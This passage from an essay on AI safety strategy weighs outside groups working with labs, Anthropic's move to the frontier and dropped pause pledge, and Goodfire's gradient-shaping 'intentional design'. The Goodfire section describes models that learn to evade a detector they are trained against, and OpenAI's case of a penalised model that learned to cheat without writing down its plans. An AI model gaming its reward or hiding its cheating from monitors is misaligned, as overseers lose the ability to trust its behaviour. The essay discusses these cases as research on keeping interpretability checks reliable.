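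Shlegeris mainly argues that moderates' work helps them form more accurate beliefs than radicals' work does. A moderate spends the day trying to persuade lab staff, who know how the models work and will notice a bad argument. A radical mostly addresses politicians and the public, who know less and have less time, so mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. The moderate also makes small, specific requests and soon finds out whether the lab grants them. Shlegeris agrees with critics that people who work with lab staff tend to become too friendly towards the companies, but he thinks the advantage of a well-informed audience is very large.

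A PauseAI volunteer replied that campaigners care about details too. One of their campaigns accused Google DeepMind of breaking specific testing commitments, and they had thought about how its staff would react. Another reader argued that big changes inside companies depend much more on internal alliances than on knowledge of the details. A third thought there might be no time to work out the details before governments have to act, in which case someone has to make the general argument now.

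The third reply is the most serious because it applies even if Shlegeris is right about everything else. A moderate may have very accurate beliefs about which cheap measures work, and those measures may still not be enough. Shlegeris doesn't claim that they are enough, or that radicals are wrong about policy. He also notes that he mostly equates being a moderate with working with lab staff, although someone could campaign for very mild regulation without meeting any lab staff.

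His argument is a reason for the detector group to talk to the lab's engineers, which it could do without taking the lab's money or letting the lab train on its tool. Redwood took part in the OpenAI review on roughly those terms. The group would learn less from occasional meetings than from a contract, but it would avoid much of the pressure to be friendly to the lab.

### What outsiders achieve

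Outsiders have sometimes changed labs' policies as well as their filters. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a lab states which dangerous abilities would require it to add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. METR now also gives technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. A group that refuses lab contracts can also get its methods adopted through law, since a lab will accept an alignment tax to avoid a large enough fine. Legal requirements are more secure than voluntary policies, which labs can change themselves.

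Radical groups might also help indirectly by making moderate ones look reasonable, or they might discredit everyone who shares their cause. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested these possibilities, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in all. Every participant read the same description of a moderate group, then read about a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group used ordinary tactics or radical ones, such as destroying property, and whether its demands were moderate or radical.

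Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

That last result matters most for AI, where the best-known radicals make radical demands but use ordinary tactics. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence and pursues it through lobbying and advertising, and the organisers of the November 2026 statement calling Anthropic unsafe collected signatures. The experiments give little reason to think that these tactics make Redwood or METR more popular. Nor do they justify property destruction, which harms its victims and could turn people against the cause in ways that an online questionnaire wouldn't detect. The participants were also members of the public, reporting their support just after reading a description.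 A lab executive deciding whether to pay for a safeguard may react differently.

### How much influence would justify the work

Suppose that working with the lab gives the detector group a chance to persuade it to hold back its next model until the safeguards are better. Let *p* be the amount by which accepting the offer raises the probability that the lab does this, and D the number of weeks by which doing so would delay dangerous AI. As before, ΔT is the speed-up in weeks and *s* is everyone else's weekly safety progress. Leaving aside any direct benefit from the detector, the group breaks even when

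p × s × D = s × ΔT, which means p = ΔT / D

The value of *s* cancels out, which helps because there is no agreed value for it. D will usually be much shorter than the lab's own pause because the lab's rivals keep working. A ten-week pause at one lab might delay dangerous AI by one week. The delay would be the full ten weeks only if the other labs stopped too. The speed-ups in the table come from the invented cases in the replaceability model.

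| Invented case | ΔT (weeks) | Break-even p if D = 1 week | Break-even p if D = 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that the lab could build in three months | 0.065 | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| Detector that nobody else would build for two years | 0.52 | 52% | 5.2% |
| Training method that others would find in three months | 0.65 | 65% | 6.5% |
| Training method that nobody else would find for two years | 5.2 | Impossible | 52% |

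In the first row, with D at one week, the group would need about one chance in fifteen of changing the lab's decision. That seems optimistic for twelve outsiders with a single contract. One chance in 150 is easier to believe, but it would be enough only if the decision spread to the other labs. For the training method in the last row, no realistic amount of influence would be enough. Oversight, by contrast, hardly speeds up research, so a board member like Christiano has a ΔT close to zero, and even a slight chance of improving a big decision would justify the job.

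The probability *p* has to be net of what the group could achieve from outside. If public criticism could raise the chance of a pause by 4 percentage points, and the group would keep quiet once it had the contract, its work inside would have to raise the chance by 10.5 points to break even in the first case. People tend to forget to subtract the effect of the lost criticism, perhaps because the meetings they attend are more vivid to them than articles they never wrote.

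A group needs less influence over a lab to justify a contract if the lab also uses the group's work for safety. Suppose *s* is 5, and take the detector that nobody else would build for two years. It speeds AI up by 0.52 weeks, which reduces safety progress by 2.6 units. If running it as a monitor adds 2 units, influence has to make up only the remaining 0.6. With D at one week, a pause adds 5 units, so the break-even probability falls from 52% to 12%. If the lab agreed to use the detector for monitoring and never for training, most of the speed-up would also disappear, and the group could justify the contract without any influence over the lab's other decisions.

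## Anthropic's move from doubt about capabilities research to the frontier

Unlike the detector group, which has one offer to decide on, Anthropic has had to decide repeatedly how close to the frontier to work. It kept its first chatbot private in 2022, but by late 2026 it was competing to lead the field. Some critics think it has strayed from its mission, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that its record vindicates its strategy.

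Critics accuse Anthropic of mission drift, a gradual move away from a founding purpose, which can look much like a justified change of strategy. A charity that treats malaria with one drug should switch if a trial shows that another works better, but it would be drifting if it switched because the second drug's maker had started paying its rent. Outsiders may struggle to tell the difference, because a drifting charity would probably cite the trial too, and its staff may sincerely believe that the trial was the reason.

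One test of a policy change is what the organisation has learned since it adopted the old policy. A company that drops a promise because of something it predicted when it made the promise hasn't learned anything new. New facts should sometimes make restraint look better and sometimes worse, so a long run of changes that all suit the organisation's finances is suspicious. If each change were independent and equally likely to go either way, an honest organisation would see four in a row favour its finances only one time in sixteen. But one big fact, such as rivals moving faster than anyone expected, could justify all four.

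### Public promises and private assurances

According to Afifi-Sabet's *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'* (2026), Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before leaving in 2021 to start Anthropic. The founders had already done capabilities research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that several of them developed scaling laws in 2019, showing that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3.

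*Core views* is the best public record of how Anthropic thought about the pace of AI progress in its early years. Anthropic did capabilities research, one of its three kinds of research, because its safety researchers needed strong models to study. It generally didn't publish this work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

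A model that is no better than its rivals probably speeds up a race less than one that is clearly ahead, so waiting to release its model made sense for a company worried about acceleration. But OpenAI set off the race anyway when it released ChatGPT later in 2022, so Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the race by only a few months.

Anthropic did not promise here to stay behind the frontier. The word "generally" describes a habit, and Anthropic warned in the same document against leaving safety-conscious researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". A careful reader in 2023 would have expected the company to build large models, keep its training methods private and think carefully before demonstrating new capabilities.

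Some people say they were told more than that in private. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's management more than once led early backers, employees and others to believe that the company would leave advancing the frontier to rivals and release only "second-best" models itself. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The account is second-hand, comes from someone hostile to the company, and describes an impression, which is weaker than a promise. But if investors and recruits did have that impression, Anthropic benefited from it and should have corrected it.

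| When | What happened | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| Early years | Leaders suggest that Anthropic won't push the frontier | Critic's report of private talk |
| 2022 | Anthropic keeps the first Claude for safety research | Its own later account |
| March 2023 | It says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research | Public statement of practice |
| September 2023 | It says it will pause if its safeguards fall behind | Public commitment |
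| 2024 onwards | It releases models that it says advance the frontier | Public releases |
| February 2026 | It removes the commitment to pause alone | Public change of policy |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower progress in capabilities | Public argument |
| November 2026 | It delays a training run and adopts a 14-day wait | Public announcement |

### The commitment to pause

Anthropic made its clearest promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The original wording was a little indirect for such an important promise, but the meaning was clear enough. It said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted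 in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The metaphor suits the company poorly, because Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't change his mind when he heard the Sirens.

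Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the automatic pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", risk reports with external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders benefited from this, since METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026 would have been harder to write without a risk report. But reporting a danger does not stop the company from adding to it, which the pause was supposed to do.

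The February change looks more like drift than learning, because competition wasn't a new fact. *Core views*, published six months before the first policy, had already warned that rapid progress might trigger competitive races. A promise to pause alone is only useful if the company would keep it under competition, since a company with no rivals could pause anyway without falling behind.

The better defence is that Anthropic learned how others would respond. Semafor notes that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. In 2023 Anthropic could reasonably hope that a public promise would lead governments to impose the same limits on everyone, but by 2026 no government had forced the leading labs to pause. But if that was the plan, the honest promise in 2023 would have been to pause if others did too. People who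 joined or invested because of the unconditional promise had reason to feel misled.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's promises were worth anything. The second conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic kept publishing its policy and its reasons for changing it. But outsiders can rely very little on a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

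Anthropic still has a looser version of its commitment to pause. Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". The old policy set the conditions for a pause in advance, whereas this commitment depends on what the company's leaders believe at the time.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research on computer use, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit in about August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) offers an explanation of how kind and intelligent people could drift without noticing.

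The argument starts from the premise that Anthropic's founders sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people building advanced AI understood its risks and were willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh thinks the company still selects for altruistic staff and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, so greed doesn't explain the move to the frontier.

The next premise is that if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead. Staying ahead then becomes close to a duty. A safeguard that might make Anthropic lose its lead now has a moral drawback as well as a commercial one, and supporters of the safeguard need a very strong argument to get it adopted. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong that argument seemed to have to be.

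As evidence, Zarkesh describes three stages in Anthropic's thinking. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to favour progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. The first stage ended well before Zarkesh arrived, so the account of it must come from colleagues. Zarkesh also lists policies that gave way under competitive pressure, including the commitment to pause and a plan, which Anthropic reversed, to stop offering "zero data retention", under which it keeps no record of what a business customer sends to Claude.

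Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. If it thought better of OpenAI, it would have less justification for its own speed, so Zarkesh worries that it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Staff feel this incentive personally too, because people who have built an identity around doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may have made the world worse.

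A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on that opinion of rivals. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic leads and 20% if a rival does, and that Anthropic has a 60% chance of leading. The overall risk is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 20%, or 17%. A new safeguard would cut the risk under Anthropic's lead to 13%, but would slow the company down and lower its chance of leading from 60% to 40%. The overall risk would then rise slightly, to 0.4 × 13% + 0.6 × 20%, or 17.2%.

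| Risk if a rival leads | Overall risk without the safeguard | Overall risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| 17% | 15.8% | 15.4% |
| 20%, or 19% if rivals copy the safeguard | 17.0% | 16.6% |

A conscientious employee would vote against the safeguard in the first row, because it makes the world slightly more dangerous, but should vote for it in the second, where the rival is only 3 percentage points safer. Nobody can measure a rival's riskiness to within 3 points, so the decision may depend on how much people at Anthropic dislike Sam Altman, which is a small example of Zarkesh's worry.

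The third row supports both Anthropic's critics and its defenders. Even a company that thinks badly of its rivals can find restraint worthwhile if they copy a little of what it does. Amodei believes Anthropic's rivals do copy it, so by his own theory Anthropic should accept costly safeguards more often than it would if it only wanted to stay ahead.

Zarkesh concludes in the letter that Anthropic's net impact is hard to justify. Zarkesh blames the company for pushing the frontier, for helping Chinese developers who train their models on Claude's answers, and for pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's hostility towards rivals and China has held back cooperation. The letter gives no figures for these claims, which are harder to establish than the claims about motives. A biased group can still make the right decision, and OpenAI and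 Google had plenty of other reasons to race each other.

Leaving a company doesn't remove bias either. Zarkesh didn't see the full extent of the earlier motivated reasoning until spending three months talking to people at other labs, safety researchers and journalists. The new view may be clearer, or it may partly reflect the opinions of new friends. The testimony is still useful because Zarkesh had worked on capabilities at Anthropic and had to admit that the work might have done harm.

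In the letter, Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians, its precedents for safety and transparency, and its efforts to raise awareness of the risks. Zarkesh considers it a meaningful unilateral sacrifice to let in outside evaluators, delay the next large training run or move a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Anthropic announced the delay four days after the letter's original date, so Zarkesh presumably added the credit for it in the update of 1 December. Zarkesh also writes that Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better.

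Zarkesh's greatest fear is that labs will stop trusting each other as they negotiate how to slow down. Any measure of progress will suit some companies better than others and be open to reasonable objections. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible basis for limits. Zarkesh sees this as an "olive branch", while accepting that the measure is rough and that OpenAI may expect to benefit from it. Anthropic could reject such a proposal for good technical reasons and be unable to tell whether those were its real reasons.

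### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

In *Core views*, Anthropic argued that safety research needs the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate, don't work on small models, and others may stop working as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably take experiments on them.

Much of this has held up, including the point about debate. But the argument supports access to models near the frontier, which a lab could have while staying a few months behind. The concern in *Core views* itself was about researchers being "far behind". Anthropic needs a further argument to justify leading.

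Amodei also argues for what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. A more famous company attracts more recruits, so leading the field helps Anthropic spread its practices this way.

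There is decent evidence that practices spread. Other labs copied Anthropic's scaling policy, and GovAI says that such frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is a substantial achievement for a voluntary policy, although METR deserves some of the credit. It is also somewhat awkward for Anthropic, because rivals copied the first version, which included the pause.

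Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. By competing to build superintelligence, it leads others to compete too, and he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate for what they are all building. He also suspects that some recruits mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei concedes part of the main objection, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that the Race to the Top works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. The disagreement therefore depends on how much extra influence Anthropic gets from being first instead of second, which neither estimates.

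Anthropic also argues that holding back alone would hand the lead to someone else. Amodei thinks a general pause is infeasible and undesirable, because AI will bring great benefits and because authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal was serious, and resume slowly if talks failed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he too doubts that the United States could do it alone. He and Amodei disagree about whether pausing first would make a deal more likely or give up the lead that would help to secure one.

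Amodei can point to decisions that went against Anthropic's commercial interests. Constantin (2026) reports in *"I take responsibility"* that Amodei said in October the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away customers under Chinese state control. These decisions count against the view that commercial pressure decides everything at Anthropic. They count less against Zarkesh, who says only that the bar is very high. Refusing Chinese-controlled customers also fits well with a belief that rivals can't be trusted.

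In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak complained that *Core views* did not discuss incentives, a gap that Zarkesh's letter later filled. He thought the company, its funders and its staff would all face enormous incentives to speed up, and that if Anthropic meant to resist them, it needed to explain how. Anthropic should have an answer to this, since its employees hold very valuable shares.

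### The training delay and the 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always looked for a "middle way" between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly, but that progress since the summer had convinced him the whole industry must slow down. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that same month over the risk of human extinction. Amodei's shift towards caution counts against the idea that the company's changes have all been in the same direction, though he was mostly asking for rules that would bind everyone.

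On 30 November Amodei announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for its model weights, the files that a thief would need to run the model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause nine months earlier.

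The other step is Anthropic's pledge to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company describes the wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the pledge hopelessly inadequate and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own.

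Lifland's group estimated what the two steps would achieve:

| Step | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's takeoff | AI research fully automated 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait, applied to every model improvement | The same milestones about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

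The 14-day wait does more than the six-week delay because Anthropic would repeat it with every important new model. The pretraining delay happens once, and research on everything else continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They attribute the modest effect to researchers continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of the takeoff, so their result isn't independent confirmation. All these figures are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate, but they are far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

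The 2–3 day figure measures only time and leaves out other benefits. If Anthropic spends six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, that improves safety whenever dangerous AI arrives, and rivals may copy the precaution. Lifland also sees some value in practising the 14-day wait before a longer one becomes necessary. But these benefits depend on what Anthropic does with the time, which outsiders can't yet judge.

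The estimate weakens the case for taking dual-use work in the hope of persuading a lab to pause. A delay like this one is worth about 2.5 days. If the lab could build the detector itself in three months, the detector group's work would speed AI up by 11 hours, and the group would need an 18% chance of causing such a delay to offset that. If nobody else would build the detector for two years, the speed-up would be 3.6 days, which is more than the group could offset even if it were certain to cause the delay.

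### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped introduce the idea of capabilities externalities. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but is racing "to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

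The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. MIRI's Nate Soares, Conjecture's co-founder Connor Leahy and leaders of PauseAI also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

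The signatories include people who want faster AI and people who want to ban superintelligence, so they can't all be objecting to Anthropic's speed. Hendrycks said that the coalition disagreed on almost everything but recognised the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with "the greater good". This is close to Zarkesh's point about duty, but much harsher. The breadth of the list is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond AI safety, but few of the signatories have any special knowledge of how safe its models are. They don't claim in the statement that OpenAI or Google is safer. They single out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

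The center's specific charges are easier to check. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the center accuses Anthropic of pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, "quietly" dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic did drop the commitments, but "quietly" is unfair, because it announced the new policy and published it in full. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, examined a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted and found it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas.

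In his November essay, Amodei answered the charge of racing by distinguishing a Race to the Top from a rush to build AI first, though he may not have had the statement in mind. The distinction describes his intentions, but his critics are more concerned with the effect on OpenAI and Google, which have to respond to Anthropic's models whatever his reasons for releasing them.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), says he has no confident answer to whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you will do it more safely than others. But he is sure that anyone who does this has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force it on them. Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous training runs, including Anthropic's, is at least a step in that direction. Soares also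 wants plain speech, and complains that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

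## Disputes over products, clients and hires at Goodfire and Epoch AI

Goodfire and Epoch AI are far smaller than Anthropic, which can lose the confidence of many safety researchers and still sell Claude to everyone else. Part of the two organisations' value came from the trust of people who worry about AI. Goodfire is developing a way of training models that its critics think could ruin an important safety check. Epoch was slow to disclose that OpenAI had paid for one of its benchmarks, and a few months later three of its researchers founded a company that aims to automate all work.

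Goodfire has always described itself as a safety company. In December 2024 it called safety "fundamental to our mission", and in 2025 its *About Us* gave its goal as a safe transition to a world with AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. But it never promised to work only on safety. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, published in July 2025, its chief executive, Eric Ho, wrote that he wanted interpretability to give developers more control over training, and that the work was also about "unlocking the full potential of artificial intelligence". Anyone who joined after that had fair warning that the company's work would go beyond safety.

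### Intentional design

Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He complains that developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again without seeing what the model is learning. "Intentional design" would let them see what each example is about to teach the model and accept only part of it.

In ordinary training, the model attempts an example, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to change each of the model's internal numbers to do slightly better. These changes are based on the gradient, and the developer can apply all of them or none. McGrath gives the example of a text that does simple maths in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate.

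The first step is to split the gradient into meaningful parts. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each of which roughly matches a concept. For each feature, the researchers calculate

Score = average over all words of (a × p)

Here *a* is how active the feature is at a given word, and *p* is how strongly the gradient points in that feature's direction. With an invented text of three words, the scores might look like this:

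| Feature | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 × 0.5 | 0 × 0.1 | 3 × 0.4 | 0.9 | Keep |
| Pirate speech | 0 × 0.2 | 2 × 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 | Drop |
| Sentences that start with "So" | 1 × 0.6 | 0 × 0.3 | 0 × 0.1 | 0.2 | Drop |

The next step is to choose which features to drop. Another AI model has already labelled each feature in plain English, so a user can write "stop talking like a pirate" and the system can find the relevant features. McGrath imagines that a language model with a written set of principles could eventually make this choice for every example.

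The last step, training on only the chosen parts, is the hardest. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the examples still reward pirate speech, and the model learns another way to produce it. McGrath's rule is "not fighting backprop", and he cites several methods that inspired Goodfire. One of them, preventative steering, artificially switches on the unwanted trait during training. Because the model already sounds like a pirate, training does little to teach it to, and the researchers switch the trait off afterwards.

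McGrath admits there are easier ways to remove pirate speech, such as rewriting the examples. His method should be more useful when nobody knows what unwanted behaviour a model will learn from the data. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, and a developer who could predict this effect could block it.

Intentional design is dual-use by McGrath's own account. He expects it to help models learn from fewer examples and to give a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more capability for the same computing power. If he is right, it would advance AI capabilities much more than the hypothetical detector group's tool, which mostly helps a model get its facts right. But Goodfire's methods are at an early stage and so far can shape only fairly simple behaviour.

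### Training against a detector

Critics of Goodfire worry less about speed than about the risk that a model trained against a detector will learn to evade it instead of improving. The detector would stop flagging problems in either case. The detector group would face the same risk.

Suppose a model makes 20 false claims in every 100 and a detector catches 16 of them. After training, the detector catches only 2. The model may now make only 2 or 3 false claims, or it may still make 20, 18 of which the detector misses. To find out, the developer needs a second detector that was not used in training. If that one catches 15, the model is still making false claims that the first detector misses. If it also catches 2, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to make false claims that both detectors miss.

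For this reason, many safety researchers want to keep interpretability out of training and use it only for the final check. Some evidence supports their worry. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with McGrath and Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, mentions OpenAI's work on "obfuscated reward hacking". When OpenAI penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing them down.

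McGrath agrees that simple versions of the method have this problem. His main counterexample is the hallucination work by Prasad and colleagues, in which the scoring probes run on a frozen copy of the model. He reports that the method kept working through training on billions of tokens (pieces of text), and that the probe could still detect false claims in the trained model. The second result is more informative, because a model that had learned to hide its errors should have been harder to read. But a model that gets a date wrong may have nothing to hide, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that deceives people on purpose.

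He also proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. A final test happens once, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. But many of the best current tools are based on the same assumption about how models store concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the rest. McGrath acknowledges this limit and calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical. He and Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the techniques probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

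Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has defended research on the question without taking a position on whether labs should use the results. Goodfire thanks him, among others, for commenting on McGrath's essay. He points out that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers already base these stand-ins on a model's behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to treat its internals differently. Some goals may also be easier to specify using the internals, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

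Nanda thinks the danger depends on the method. A model usually learns whatever is easiest, so a method that leaves it an easy, acceptable way to do the task is safer than one that blocks the only way. He worries more about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, because each new probe rules out another way for the model to hide information, until its internal states become hard to read at all. With a single frozen probe, researchers can probably train a fresh one afterwards and see what the model is doing. Nanda calls these guesses, and experiments on small models could test them with little compute.

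He also doubts that there is much of a safety check to ruin yet. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and at the time he thought labs used interpretability only experimentally when deciding whether a model was safe. This is a reasonable point about early 2026, but it won't reassure people who hope to rely on such a check later.

The best reply to Nanda is that a lab under commercial pressure will probably use a technique that seems to stop a model cheating, if nobody has shown that it teaches the model to hide the cheating. Nanda expected frontier labs to be slow to adopt such methods because their training systems are hard to modify. But commenters pointed out that a lab could run a probe on the model's answers late in training and add the result to the reward, and one thought this would take a few days to set up. Nanda's case for doing the experiments still holds, because outsiders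 could also use them to show that a technique is dangerous. But it does little to settle whether the company selling the technique should be the one to judge when it is safe.

### What McGrath promised about lab customers

After the essay appeared, McGrath debated it on an online forum with a critic who feared that Goodfire would sell these methods to frontier labs. McGrath wrote that he would endorse using them in something as risky as a frontier training run only if there were a strong solution for keeping a separate test. He also committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence, and was surprised that he needed to.

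The critic asked whether the commitment would rule out the leading labs as customers, since they openly say that they are trying to build self-improving AI. McGrath thought they were very unlikely to become major customers anyway. He reasoned that each lab would want exclusive use of the technology, leaving Goodfire with hardly any buyers to choose from. He also thought that a lab facing an enormous bill would prefer to build its own version, and that it would be hard to fit Goodfire's methods into a lab's training system without revealing how they worked.

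But McGrath declined to promise that Goodfire would never sell to the leading labs, for three reasons:

- Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless.
- If it found a training method that met its safety standard, the method would be worthless unless somebody used it on the models that mattered.
- Some techniques might be good for alignment and produce only a small, limited gain in capability, such as reducing hallucinations or adjusting a model's behaviour in response to feedback.

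The first two are good reasons not to ban lab customers altogether, but Goodfire could have made a narrower promise to sell labs only monitoring tools until an independent group had confirmed that a separate test still worked after training. That promise would have allowed the monitoring sales, and the second reason already assumes that the method has met a high standard. Only the third reason conflicts with the promise, because it would let Goodfire sell training methods before anyone had solved the testing problem if it judged the capability gain to be small.

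The policy lets Goodfire decide what counts as a strong solution and what counts as a small gain. McGrath's commitment on superintelligence also covers only Goodfire's own work, not what its customers do. A lab could buy a Goodfire training tool and use it on a model that helps design the next model without Goodfire technically breaking its promise.

The critic thought Goodfire's work would most likely reach the labs through one of them buying the company. This would get around most of McGrath's commercial objections, since a lab that owned Goodfire wouldn't need to worry about exclusivity or trade secrets. New owners would also decide whether to keep McGrath's assurances. The critic couldn't see how else investors expected to make their money back at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

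Goodfire might also make money from studying scientific models. With the company Prima Mente, it found that a model for predicting Alzheimer's disease was relying on the length of DNA fragments in the blood, and discoveries like that could be worth a lot to drug companies. McGrath confirmed that intentional design was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits, but the critic had heard the opposite from people who had worked with the company. Neither gave figures. Later that month Goodfire published a post on reading the internal activity of a trillion-parameter model. This suggests it wants its tools to work on the largest models, but it isn't clear from the post who will buy them.

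The critic's other complaint was that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath called the point fair and said that the standard paperwork no longer included them, but wouldn't discuss the details. He accepted that Goodfire would lose some trust over this. It should, because a company that asks outsiders to rely on its judgement needs employees who are free to tell them when that judgement is poor.

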